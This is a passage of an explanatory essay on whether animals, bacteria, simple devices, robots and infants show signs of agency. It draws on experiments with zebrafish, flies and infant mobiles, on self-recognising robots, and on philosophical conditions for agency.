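To test whether the fish learn, the team ran a longer experiment of 240 trials. For most of it, 100 larvae received their feedback 225 milliseconds late, while 103 others had normal feedback throughout. Initially, the delay lengthened the first bout of each trial (p < 10⁻²⁰), but this effect shrank considerably as the trials went on. When normal feedback returned, the fish that had experienced the delay made shorter bouts than they had before it. This after-effect would be expected if the fish had learned to predict late feedback,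 although the statistical evidence for it was modest (p = 0.02).

Many neuroscientists expect to find forward models in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The team destroyed the Purkinje cells, large neurons on which the cerebellum's output depends, in 173 fish and repeated the experiment with them and 170 controls that had received the same drug. The fish without Purkinje cells still reacted immediately to late feedback, even more strongly than the controls, but they no longer showed the later improvement. The team concluded that a cerebellar model gradually adjusts a controller that can work without the model.

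The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence about immediate reactions. Improvement with practice was just significant in the control fish (p = 0.046) and not significant in the fish without Purkinje cells (p = 0.61), but a direct comparison of the trained fish in the two groups found no clear difference (p = 0.35). The after-effect was not significant in either group, so we can infer little from its absence after the damage.

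The first 220 milliseconds of a bout can't depend on that bout's feedback, so they reflect the fish's stored settings. The tail beat in this period grew stronger over the experiment, and one direct comparison showed clearly that it grew less in fish without Purkinje cells (p = 0.007). However, in the original experiment the beat also grew stronger in larvae that never had delayed feedback. Markov and colleagues suggest that even the "normal" feedback was new to the fish, because the projector lags slightly behind the tail and a fish with its head fixed can't feel acceleration or flowing water. That is plausible, but it makes the result evidence of slow adjustment in general, not of a learned expectation about the delay.

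Recordings from the cerebellum fit a changing prediction somewhat better. In nine larvae that adapted to late feedback, about 9% of the recorded spots gradually responded less during the larvae's bouts, then recovered when normal feedback returned. The proportion was below 1% in eight larvae that did not adapt and in eight with normal feedback (p = 0.011 across the groups). The change did not simply follow how much the fish swam. A prediction that the fish was revising downwards should produce this pattern, but so might any setting that the fish was adjusting slowly.

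According to *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive Feedback Control*, Ahrens and colleagues had earlier found that damage to the inferior olive stopped larvae from adapting to changed feedback. The inferior olive sends the Purkinje cells what many researchers consider a teaching signal, yet in the later study, larvae that had lost their Purkinje cells still made these rapid adjustments. In *A behavioral and modeling study of control algorithms*, Holman, Lai and colleagues (2023) still considered the algorithms behind this behaviour incompletely understood.

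### When swimming achieves nothing

Cutting off the feedback for longer produces a different reaction, which is harder to explain without some form of comparison. A larva whose swimming no longer moves the scene first swims harder and sometimes struggles, then stops swimming for tens of seconds, although the stripes are still drifting. Infants also react when an experimenter disconnects a mobile that their kicks had been moving.

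*Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (Mu, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) traced the giving up to a circuit in the hindbrain. Neurons that release noradrenaline combine visual input with a copy of the motor command and signal a mismatch when the fish swims but the scene does not change in response. These neurons excite glia, non-neuronal cells that add up the mismatches and eventually trigger neurons that suppress swimming. Across 14 fish, the average glial signal reflected the probability that a swim would bring feedback.

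*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that the fish give up because they are tired. A drug that blocks the glial response to noradrenaline left the initial burst of effort unchanged but made the fish less likely to give up. If exhausted muscles had stopped the fish, blocking that signal shouldn't have kept them going. Blocking a different noradrenaline receptor reduced the initial effort instead.

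The circuit therefore seems to compare what the fish does with what follows. It might need only a crude expectation, such as "after a swim, the scene moves back", without any estimate of how far. It might also fail to measure control. The contingency between an action and an event, meaning how much the action changes the event's probability, is

contingency = P(event | action) − P(event | no action)

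If the scene moved back after 80% of swims and also during 80% of equally long pauses, the contingency would be zero, although most swims would seem to have worked. A fish that tracked only how often the scene moved back after a swim would keep swimming, while one that compared this with how often it moved back during pauses should give up. Replaying one fish's feedback to a second fish, which would have no control over the scene, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

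### Control over heat and shock

Experiments on flies have tested control more directly. In the heat experiment mentioned earlier, an infrared laser warms a tethered fly whenever its turning force falls in one half of its range. *PKC in motorneurons underlies self-learning, a form of motor learning in Drosophila* describes how experimenters ensure that the fly can predict the heat only from its own behaviour. They find the fly's strongest left and right turns by rotating a pattern around it, take the midpoint as straight flight, and then remove the pattern. They choose at random which half to punish for each fly. After training the fly in two-minute periods, they turn the laser off and record which turns it makes.

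Normal flies continue to avoid the punished half in a test without heat. A controller that only changed its behaviour when it got hot would not do this, so the fly has learned something about its own turning. But it may not have learned to predict heat, because the heat might just have weakened its tendency to turn towards that half. *Wings of Change* places the change in the motor neurons that steer the fly, which fits a weakened tendency at least as well as a stored prediction.

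Brembs contrasts this "self-learning" with "world-learning", in which the fly learns about an outside stimulus. When both are possible, world-learning slows self-learning through neurons in the mushroom bodies, a part of the brain. He argues that learning about the world leaves the animal's behaviour flexible, so changing the behaviour itself is worthwhile only if the situation proves stable.

The shock experiments in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, which made some flies helpless, add the replay condition. A "master" fly received a shock whenever it rested for more than a second, and the shock stopped as soon as it walked. A "yoked" fly in a separate chamber received the same shocks at the same times, whatever it was doing. After 20 minutes, the experimenters turned off the shocks and watched for another ten. The 220 yoked flies remained less active than the 220 masters,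 with fewer but longer pauses. The masters had received just as many shocks as the yoked flies, but did not differ from 174 flies that had received none.

When yoked flies gained control, they behaved like still-yoked flies for the first five minutes and only gradually came to resemble the masters. Whatever they had learned persisted for a while after it stopped being true, as an expectation about their own effectiveness would.

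*On the nature of grief*, a 2026 review, takes this work as confirming that the lack of control, not the stressor itself, causes the effects. Heat had produced similar effects in earlier experiments, so they aren't specific to electric shock. But the groups differed in when they were shocked as well as in their control over the shocks. Master flies were always at rest when shocked, while yoked flies were sometimes walking. If a shock makes a fly less likely to repeat what it was doing, yoked flies will walk less even if they don't estimate how much control they have.

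The experimenters recognised this problem and looked at shocks that arrived while both flies were resting. The yoked flies still took longer to start walking, so the two groups did respond differently to the same event, but shocks the yoked flies had received earlier while walking could have caused the difference. A cleaner comparison would give yoked flies only shocks that start during rest and end at a time unrelated to their walking.

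### Expecting a better place to lay eggs

An animal can have expectations that don't concern its own movements, so even clear evidence of expectation may not be evidence for the sign. In *An internal expectation guides Drosophila egg-laying decisions*, Vijayan, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how female flies choose where to lay eggs among patches of jelly with different amounts of sugar. The flies prefer less sugar, presumably because the rotting parts of a fruit, where they like to lay, have lost much of theirs. They accept a patch with 200 millimolar sugar if the alternative has 500, but avoid it if the alternative has none. Since they can't see or smell the sugar from a distance, they must retain something from earlier visits.

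To test whether flies remember better patches or retain very little and lay whenever the sugar level has just dropped, the team put the sweetest patch in the middle of a chamber, with the medium patch on one side and the sugar-free patch on the other. A fly walking from the middle to the medium patch always experiences a drop, so it should lay there if it responds only to drops, but hold back if it remembers the better, sugar-free patch. Flies that had visited the sugar-free patch within about the last 30 seconds laid almost no eggs on the medium one, and their rate of laying rose as more time passed since that visit. In other chambers, flies that hadn't been on a sugar-free patch for more than about four minutes laid sooner once they reached one.

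The team concludes that flies compare the current patch with an expectation about the available options. A running average of recently tasted patches might be enough to provide that expectation if the fly crosses the sweet middle quickly. Either way, the fly subtracts an expected value from an actual one, as a comparator does. But the calculation doesn't use a motor command, so it would also work if an experimenter carried the fly from patch to patch.

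### Signals from motor to sensory neurons

An observer who only watches behaviour will always have trouble ruling out a sufficiently sophisticated feedback controller. Recording from neurons is a more direct test, because a corollary discharge should reach sensory neurons when the animal moves, whether or not the movement produces feedback.

Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon (2015), in *Cellular evidence for efference copy in Drosophila visuomotor processing*, recorded from individual visual neurons in tethered, flying fruit flies. During rapid turns, the neurons received a movement-related signal with the right direction and timing to suppress their responses to the visual motion that the turn would cause. In neurons that respond to movement of the whole scene, the timing suggested that the signal came from an internal prediction and not from feedback from the fly's body. In neurons that respond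 to small objects, the signal could have come from either source. These recordings are much better evidence of an expectation than the steadiness of the fly's torque, and they suggest that Heisenberg and Wolf were at least partly right to propose a gate.

Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, identified a single neuron with a similar function in crickets. A singing cricket is loud enough to dull its own hearing, and this neuron inhibits the auditory neurons while the cricket sings. This is a corollary discharge in that a signal about the command to sing reaches the senses. But the inhibition doesn't require any representation of how the song should sound, so it wouldn't be enough for the cricket to notice a wrong note. The noradrenaline neurons in the zebrafish come closer to a comparison, since their activity depends on whether the swim worked.

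Jékely and colleagues argue that reafference is useful even without a corollary discharge, so many animals may manage without such a signal. Comb jellies, gelatinous sea animals that swim with rows of beating cilia, are an example. A small weight in a comb jelly's balance organ rests on four groups of cilia. When the animal tilts, the weight presses on them, which changes how the swimming cilia beat and turns the animal upright. This works equally well whether the jelly's own swimming or a wave caused the tilt. Telling the two causes apart might allow finer control, but it would require a form of corollary discharge.

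An animal can detect even the loss of feedback without a copy of the command. Sponges pump water through their bodies, and cilia inside them can signal when the flow stops. That signal could presumably be the same whether the sponge had stopped pumping or something had blocked its channels. To tell these apart, the sponge would also need a record of what it was doing.

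## Which simple devices pass the test, and what would exclude them?

It is easy to build a machine that keeps a record of its own actions. The solar-panel controller described here is hypothetical, but it differs only slightly from equipment in common use and shows both parts of the sign.

### A solar-panel controller

A solar panel delivers the most power at one particular voltage. That voltage shifts with the light and temperature, so a controller has to keep tracking it. A common method is to change the voltage slightly at regular intervals and reverse direction whenever the power drops.

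Suppose an engineer adds two features. A random number generator inside the controller determines when it nudges, so no outside event explains the timing. The controller also stores an estimate of the slope, which is the number of watts it gains for each extra volt, and predicts the result of each nudge:

predicted change in power = slope × nudge

It then measures the actual change, subtracts the prediction and uses the error to correct the slope:

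new slope = old slope + error ÷ nudge

The device next nudges the voltage in whichever direction should now raise the power. Here are three half-volt nudges, starting from a slope of +4 watts per volt.

| Nudge | Predicted change | Measured change | Error | New slope | Next direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +2 W | +2 W | 0 | +4 | Up |
| Up | +2 W | −1 W | −3 W | −2 | Down |
| Down | +1 W | +1 W | 0 | −2 | Down |

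The second nudge took the voltage past its best value. The controller had predicted a gain of 2 watts, but power fell by 1 watt, so the slope changed sign and the controller reversed. In steady light, a fourth nudge would undo the first and lose 2 watts, and the controller would reverse again. The voltage therefore keeps moving back and forth around its best value.

The device would also correct for reversed feedback. If someone swapped the wires so that a command to go up lowered the voltage, the first prediction would fail, the slope would change sign, and the next nudge would go the right way. The tethered flies took much longer to do something similar.

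A defender of the sign could object that the prediction doesn't affect what the controller does. Since the error is the measured change minus old slope × nudge, the old slope cancels out of the second equation, and the new slope is the measured change divided by the nudge. A controller that predicted nothing would make the same nudges. This is easily fixed by having the controller correct only half of each error. Its earlier predictions then affect what it does next and make it less sensitive to brief flickers in the light. In the example, it would nudge upwards once more before reversing.

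The random number generator is also open to dispute, because Martius and colleagues argued that randomness from outside a robot's own dynamics makes the robot less autonomous. An engineer could replace the generator with a circuit that follows fixed rules but behaves erratically, and the timing would still have no outside trigger.

A more serious weakness is that the controller treats any change in power after a nudge as the result of the nudge. If a passing cloud reduces the panel's power by 3 watts during the first nudge, the power falls by 1 watt instead of rising by 2, and the controller reverses even though the nudge helped. Wilkins and Stathis propose comparing an action with doing nothing. To make this comparison, the controller could sometimes hold the voltage still and measure the change in power. If the power falls by 3 watts when it does nothing and by 1 watt when it nudges, the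 effect of the nudge is −1 − (−3) = +2 watts. This works only if the cloud has the same effect in both cases, which Wilkins and Stathis also assume. But the extra code is short, so requiring this comparison still wouldn't exclude the controller.

### A bacterium that tumbles

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium of the human gut, swims by rotating long corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella. When they all turn in one direction, they form a bundle and the cell runs roughly straight for about a second. Some flagella then switch direction, the bundle separates, and the cell tumbles into a more or less random orientation. It tumbles even in a uniform liquid, so it satisfies the first half of the sign.

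During a run, the cell in effect compares the current concentration of an attractant, such as a sugar, with the concentration over the last few seconds. If the concentration is rising, the next tumble tends to come later. Suppose a cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs typically last 2 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. A typical run towards the sugar brings it 40 micrometres closer and a typical run away takes it 20 micrometres further off, so it gets closer by about 20 micrometres every 3 seconds, although each tumble is random.

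A defender of the sign has a better case for excluding the bacterium than for excluding the controller. The cell compares the present with the recent past, not with a prediction based on what its flagella are doing. If an experimenter added sugar to the liquid, the cell would prolong its run in the same way, even though its swimming hadn't caused the increase. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) add in *Defining Agency* that the cell has no information about its own movement through space. It has only one quantity that rises and falls, and that tends to increase over time because of how the cell works.

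If the recent concentration counts as an expectation that nothing will change, then any device that responds to a rate of change has expectations, and the second half of the sign excludes very little. On the stricter reading, the controller passes and the bacterium fails, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the bacterium is the better candidate for agency.

### Robots that pick out their own signals

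Some robots use prediction to separate the effects of their own movements from other events. This looks more demanding than finding the best voltage, and the robots' builders often describe it in terms of a sense of agency.

Pitti, Mori and colleagues (2009), in *Contingency Perception and Agency Measure in Visuo-Motor Spiking Neural Networks*, built a robotic head with two cameras and three motors and gave it no task. A simulated network of neurons connected the cameras to the motors, and connections strengthened between neurons that reliably fired in sequence within about 20 milliseconds. After ten minutes the connections had settled, and the robot kept switching between fixing its gaze on something and looking elsewhere.

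The team scored the match between the network's predictions and its input with an "agency index", based on a standard measure from information retrieval:

index = 2 × correct predictions ÷ (predictions made + inputs to be predicted)

For example, if the network predicts activity at 40 points and 90 points become active, 10 of which it had predicted, the index is 20 ÷ 130, or about 0.15. The robot's average was slightly higher than this when it looked around normally. The index fell below 0.1 when the camera images were delayed by 300 milliseconds, and was about 0.05 with delays of more than half a second.

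These results are what we'd expect if the index measured self-caused feedback. The index also rose sharply when the robot faced a mirror, although the robot had to wear an eye-catching mask for this to work well. But the index rose to similar values when the robot faced another person, whose movements the robot didn't produce. When the robot turns its head, a static scene all shifts in the same direction, whereas a reflection or a person moves against the background and stands out. The index therefore seems to separate moving figures from static scenery better than it separates self from other. Pitti and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly separate self from other, and suggest that it reflects how well the robot and the other person are coordinated.

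Schillaci, Ritter and colleagues (2016), in *Body Representations for Robot Ego-Noise Modelling and Prediction*, applied the approach to sound. Ego-noise is the noise a robot makes as it moves. A robot that can predict this noise from its motor commands can use the predictions to help tell it from other sounds. Wilkins and Stathis see the same weakness in this work as in the two-legged robot whose predictions came to include gravity. If a fan always runs while the robot is learning, for instance, the robot's predictions may include the fan's noise.

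Wilkins and Stathis tested their program, which compares acting with doing nothing, on simulated agents. One was the chicken that crosses a road full of cars in the video game *Freeway*. The program separated the chicken's movements from those of the cars using only the images. Another agent could turn its view while standing on a platform that also turned. The program estimated both rotations, even when they went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Wilkins and Stathis point out that the program doesn't recognise the chicken's body as a separate thing, because they gave it no means of doing so. They also had to tell it which action counted as doing nothing.

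More recent robots pass versions of some well-known tests of self-recognition. *Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) describes one that learned how its motor commands change what it sees. In front of a mirror, it predicts the moving image with little error and classifies the image as itself. In front of people or other robots, its estimate of the probability that it is seeing itself drops. Another robot passes a version of the mirror test, in which an animal sees a mark on its face in a mirror and touches the mark. One neural network has learned what the robot's face looks like, and a second has learned to reach for the face. A coloured sticker causes a large prediction error in one region of the image, which makes the robot reach towards that place.

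Butz and colleagues leave conscious experience out of this functional notion of a self. They also propose a harder test, in which a robot sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, with a hammer above one. To find out which arm is its own, the robot should raise a finger and see which arm responds, then pull its arm away only if it is under the hammer. This would test whether a robot acts in order to find something out, which the mirror tests don't. But a programmer who knew about the test could write a short routine that passes it.

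Controlling an image is also different from recognising it as part of oneself. *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self* (2021) makes this point with eye movements. When a person looks to the left, everything in view shifts across the retina, so if control were enough, everything the person could see would be part of her. The article proposes that a self also requires private signals, which only the system's own body can produce. Touch and the sense of limb position do this job in people, and pressure sensors and joint readings might do it in robots. But that would exclude only the simplest robots, since joint sensors are standard equipment. (Whether a match between prediction and feedback ever amounts to knowing that one was the cause is a separate question, which research on infants has pursued further.)

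### Three conditions for agency

To exclude these devices, a definition of agency needs a condition beyond the behavioural sign. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They consider each necessary for agency and the three together sufficient.

Individuality means that the system creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings. An observer can call a table, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but nothing in these objects makes them a unit. A cell builds and repairs its own membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. Each would run down if isolated from the rest. On their view, robots usually count as individuals only because their parts are bolted together and a designer judges how well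 the whole works.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its environment. It's tempting to define this by who supplies the energy, but then a gliding bird would hardly be acting, since the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures such as Seth's have trouble with someone who dives off a cliff, because almost all of the dive looks the same as an accidental fall. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry by who changes the conditions of the interaction:

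d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

change in *p* = *H*(*S*), during an interval *T*

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its environment and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. Agent and environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, the agent's own state sometimes changes one of the conditions, *p*. For example, a diver who pushes off a rock with her legs falls because of gravity, but her push changed the conditions under which gravity acts on her, from standing on rock to being in the air.

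The first two conditions still let in the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which come from the person but aren't actions. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude them with the third condition, normativity, which requires the system to regulate its interaction by a norm of its own. Their basic example is survival. A cell that takes in too little energy falls apart, so some outcomes are better or worse for the cell itself, whatever an observer wants from it. Meeting a norm isn't enough without asymmetry. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the result is good by the kitten's own norm, but the mother is the one who acts.

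Burge's *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) also places agency well below the level of human decisions. Roughly, he counts behaviour as agency when it is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, rather than a process in one of its parts, and serves the organism's functions. The organism doesn't need to represent a goal. The norms are "natural" because they come from what the organism's capacities are for. Burge's account therefore doesn't require the organism to keep producing itself, as Barandiaran and colleagues' does, though in practice the two accounts will give the same result for most living things.

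The table applies the conditions one at a time.

| Condition | Solar controller | *E. coli* | Robot at a mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without a current trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it starts its own movements |
| Compares feedback with a prediction based on its action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individuality | No, or debatable if it powers itself | Yes | No |
| Interactional asymmetry | Yes, taken alone | Yes | Yes, taken alone |
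| A norm of its own | No | Yes, if its metabolism guides its swimming | No |
| Behaviour of a whole organism (Burge) | No | Probably | No |

The words "taken alone" matter because Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the other two conditions. On a strict reading of their account, something that isn't an individual can't be the source of an action.

Not everyone agrees that a bacterium should count as an agent. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco objects that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used to describe human behaviour. He warns that applying it to all of life risks attributing a kind of hidden self-awareness to every organism. But the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set don't mention awareness, so the risk comes more from how readers understand the word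 than from the definition. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. She therefore treats the minimal conditions for simple behaviour separately.

Adding these conditions doesn't make the sign work as a behavioural test. Suppose an engineer steers a tiny bead by remote control so that it copies every run and tumble of a bacterium. An observer who sees only the movements can't tell the two apart, although only the bacterium satisfies the three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that behaviour alone is weaker evidence for these features than an examination of the mechanism. But once an observer has examined the mechanism, it's unclear how much the sign adds.

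### Whose norm is it?

Even the bacterium's pass is qualified, because the example Barandiaran and colleagues use is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, the chemistry that keeps it alive. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, report that since the 1960s researchers have mostly studied how bacteria swim towards or away from chemicals as independent of metabolism. In metabolism-independent swimming, a receptor detects a substance and adjusts the flagella whether or not the cell can use the substance. A cell that swam only in this way would swim towards a useless chemical that happened to fit the receptor.

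This matters because Barandiaran and colleagues add a restriction in a footnote. They say that a part that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on the system like an outside constraint. A sensing pathway that worked regardless of the cell's needs would seem to fit this description, even though it is inside the cell and is a product of evolution. The bacterium would then be closer to the solar controller than the table suggests.

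Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, cites experiments which indicate that *E. coli* has both kinds of mechanism, one that senses its surroundings and one that senses its metabolism. This probably strengthens the case that it passes the test. His simulations suggest why it might need both, since simple versions of either kind failed to prolong survival in some situations. Presumably, a cell that senses only its surroundings can't tell when it has had enough of something, and one that senses only its metabolism gets no warning before a change affects it. A simple switch between the two mechanisms was enough to combine them. Egbert and colleagues had already shown that a simulated protocell, a very simple model of a cell, can find its way using its metabolism alone.

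The solar controller would also come closer to meeting the conditions if it had no battery and ran on power from its own panel. It would then shut down if it set the voltage badly enough. Its calculations and its power supply would therefore support each other, much as the definition of an individual requires of two processes. The controller would also regulate its contact with the environment in a way that keeps both processes going.

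One reply is that the controller always seeks maximum power, whether it is close to shutting down or has plenty to spare, so its norm is fixed in the way the footnote rules out. But an engineer could make it search faster when its supply runs low. The remaining difference is that a controller that shuts down at dusk starts again at dawn, while a cell whose metabolism stops soon decays. The cell therefore has to do more to stay in existence, but it's less clear that this makes the difference between acting and not acting.

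### Self-maintaining patterns in software

A simulation can avoid this problem by starting without any permanent hardware for the system to rely on. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues used Sensorimotor Lenia, a version of a simulated world called Lenia. This world is a grid of cells, each holding a number that a fixed rule repeatedly updates from the numbers around it. It has no built-in bodies, sensors or motors. The researchers used machine learning to search for rules and starting states that produce compact moving patterns. They found patterns that change shape when they hit an obstacle, move off in a new direction and stay in one piece. Many also coped with obstacles and disturbances that hadn't been part of the search.

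Such a pattern seems closer to having its own norm than the robot at the mirror does, because it consists only of activity that has to renew itself at every step, and a bad collision can destroy it. The researchers searched for patterns that survive, but that doesn't necessarily make the norm theirs. Natural selection also favoured bacteria that survive, and Barandiaran and colleagues don't exclude bacteria for that reason.

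It's harder to say whether the pattern regulates anything. The rule that holds it together also turns it away from the wall, so the turn may be just a bounce that happens to leave the pattern intact. A candle flame raises the same problem. It keeps itself going by melting its own fuel, and it bends in a draught without going out, but few people would call the bending an action. One test would be to weaken a pattern slightly and see whether it then responds to obstacles differently, in a way that makes up for the damage. If the damage only made the pattern more fragile, the case for a norm would be weak.

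Another difference is that a cell has to take in food to continue, while the computer updates a Lenia pattern whatever the pattern does. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to depend on conditions in its environment. A pattern that needs nothing but free space meets this requirement only weakly.

### Does self-maintenance exclude too much?

Many clear cases of action have nothing to do with staying alive, and some work against it. A hunger striker who refuses a meal is acting on a norm, and a theory that tied agency to survival would have trouble explaining why the refusal counts as an action. Similarly, a household robot might plan a route, detect a mistake and try another way, and a theory that denied it agency because its body was made in a factory would seem to use the wrong criterion.

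Barandiaran and colleagues reply that the self-maintaining network of processes could consist of patterns of brain activity, loops between sensing and movement, or social habits, as well as a metabolism. They regard life as sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions, but not as necessary. The threat an action responds to doesn't have to be immediate either. Barandiaran later traced agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025). On this broader view, the hunger striker may be maintaining the commitments that make her the person she is, at the expense of her body.

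This reply works better for the hunger striker than for the robot. A habit that fades without practice and prompts its own repetition arguably maintains itself. The learned connections in Pitti and colleagues' robot head don't, because they stopped changing after training and the robot didn't need to do anything to preserve them. The reply would work better for a robot whose skills decayed without use and that acted to keep them. But broadening the condition could also admit devices that the narrower version was meant to exclude.

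*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) drops the self-maintenance requirement and explicitly allows for artificial agents. It defines agency by the ability to make counterfactual models, meaning models of what would happen if one acted differently. This definition would admit a robot that plans by comparing possible routes, and would probably exclude *E. coli*, which doesn't seem to represent alternatives. However, it might also readmit the solar controller. After its second nudge, the controller's slope of −2 watts per volt implies that lowering the voltage by half a volt would gain 1 watt and raising it by half a volt would lose 1. The controller chooses between the two on that basis, so excluding it would require some minimum standard for what counts as a model.

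## Do infants who move a mobile know that they are the cause?

A sense of agency requires representing oneself as the cause of what follows an action, and a device can choose sensibly between actions without doing that. Adults can say whether they think they caused something. Three-month-old infants can't, so researchers have to rely on their behaviour and on brain recordings, as they do with flies. But almost every infant eventually develops a sense of agency, so the question is when it appears. Research on infants is also relevant to judging machines, because programmers have used several rival mechanisms to reproduce infants' behaviour in one well-known experiment, and some of those mechanisms don't represent causes at all.

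### A ribbon from foot to mobile

According to *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021), the mobile experiment began at home, when the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier was trying to stop her six-week-old son crying while she studied. She tied the silk belt of her dress to his foot and to the mobile above him, so that his kicks moved it. He kicked more while the belt was attached and stopped when it wasn't. Rovee and Rovee published a formal version in 1969, after one reviewer had dismissed the result as "something a cockroach could learn". In that study, young infants doubled or even tripled their kicking within minutes.

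In the most common version, the infant lies in a crib with a ribbon tied to one ankle. For a three-minute baseline, the other end is attached to an empty stand. For the next nine minutes, it is attached to the stand that holds the mobile, and harder kicks move the mobile more. For the last three minutes, it is back on the empty stand.

Rovee-Collier's group found that the increase in kicking was specific to the leg connected to the mobile by a ribbon. When they moved the ribbon to the other leg, the infants began to kick more with that leg and less with the first. This counts against the explanation of the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who had seen his son do something similar and attributed it to joy, because a joyful infant should wave all its limbs. Other experimenters have added a control group whose mobile moves about as often but independently of the infant, and the infants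 with real control move more.

In *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025) note that recent studies have found the effect harder to demonstrate than early studies suggested, and that infants reliably single out the limb connected to the mobile only from about five or six months.

Rovee-Collier explained the kicking as reinforcement, in which the infant repeats an action because a reward follows it. Later researchers often took the kicking as evidence of a sense of agency, because the infant seems to have discovered that it makes the mobile move.

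### A simulated infant that repeats what works

In 2018, Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and her colleagues tested this second reading by simulating an infant that could not make such a discovery. Their "babybot", as Spisak and colleagues describe it, has four limbs, each of which can be high, in the middle or low. At each step it can raise a limb, lower it or hold it still, and it tends to repeat movements after which the mobile moved. Although it predicts nothing and keeps no record of what causes what, it comes to move the limb connected to the mobile more than the others, and its learning follows roughly the same course as an infant's.

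Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, built a similar agent that is simple enough to follow by hand. Each limb starts with a 20% chance of moving at each step. If a limb moves and the mobile swings, that limb's chance of moving rises by 1%. If the limb moves and the mobile doesn't swing, the chance falls by 0.5%. Every movement of the connected leg therefore makes the next one more likely. An arm gets credit only when the leg happens to move at the same moment, so if the limbs move independently, the average change per arm movement is at first

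0.2 × 1% − 0.8 × 0.5% = −0.2%

and the arm gradually moves less. (Once the leg moves more than a third of the time, coincidences are common enough for the arms to gain too.)

Spisak and colleagues also describe a simulation built on the opposite assumption. The psychologist John Watson and his collaborators noticed that infants often smile and coo at a mobile they control, as if it were a companion. They modelled an agent that acts, waits for a reaction and chooses its actions to learn as much as possible about whether something is responding to it. The model accounted for how infants behaved towards a simple robot that reacted to their sounds. Infants can therefore behave in much the same way whether they are looking for contingencies or merely repeating what works, so the rise in kicking is little evidence of which they are doing.

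### What a match leaves out

Infants have also seemed to pass a more direct test of the comparator. From about three months, they look differently at a live video of their own legs than at a distorted view of them or at another infant's legs, which suggests that they can tell when what they see matches what they are doing. Many researchers took this ability as a sign of an emerging sense of agency, by analogy with the theory that adults feel they caused an event when the feedback matches their prediction.

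Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019), in *A match does not make a sense*, argue that this inference is invalid. On their definition, someone with a sense of agency represents something like "my action caused that event", which includes at least two components: that one event caused another and that the action was mine. A match between prediction and observation contains neither. At best it represents that the two are equal, and it may not even represent that, since a mechanism could sort signals into two bins without registering why they differ. They borrow the psychologist Jean Mandler's example of an industrial machine that can separate nuts from bolts without having a concept of either.

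They apply this to the robot that learned to filter out the noise of its own motors. Perhaps the robot only sorts sounds into two categories, which its engineers think of as "self" and "other". Perhaps the engineers programmed those labels into it. Or perhaps the robot infers from the match that its own movement produced the sound. Only in this last case would the robot have a sense of agency, and that sense would come from the inference rather than the match.

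A defender of the comparator can reply that a match was never meant to be sufficient for a sense of agency. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues accept this about the theory but not about the experiments. A match may be a good indicator in adults, who presumably have whatever else a sense of agency requires, but it is in doubt whether infants and robots have those other components. A defender could also reply that an infant might have learned the labels "self" and "other" earlier in life, but those labels still don't represent a cause.

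I think the best defence is that what a signal represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Suppose an infant moves a limb that has produced matches when it wants the mobile to swing, and keeps that limb still when it has had enough. The match would then function much as the thought "I did that" does, even if the infant's brain doesn't represent the cause, the effect and the owner separately. But this defence supports the complaint about the experiments, because an infant that looks longer at one video than at another hasn't shown that it uses the match in this way.

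A match also doesn't show that the action had any effect, as with the robot whose predictions came to include gravity. If an infant happened to kick in time with a motorised mobile, it would get a match every time. It would have to stop kicking for a while to discover that its kicks weren't moving the mobile.

(Other critics have doubted that a match is even necessary. Synofzik and colleagues, whose 2008 review Zaadnoordijk and colleagues discuss, pointed out that people sometimes claim an action as their own although prediction and feedback disagree.)

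### When the mobile stops responding

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suggest looking at what infants do after the mobile is disconnected. An infant that expects its kicks to move the mobile should be surprised when they stop working, and may kick more before giving up. Psychologists call this brief rise an extinction burst. The babybot doesn't produce one, because each unrewarded kick only makes the next less likely.

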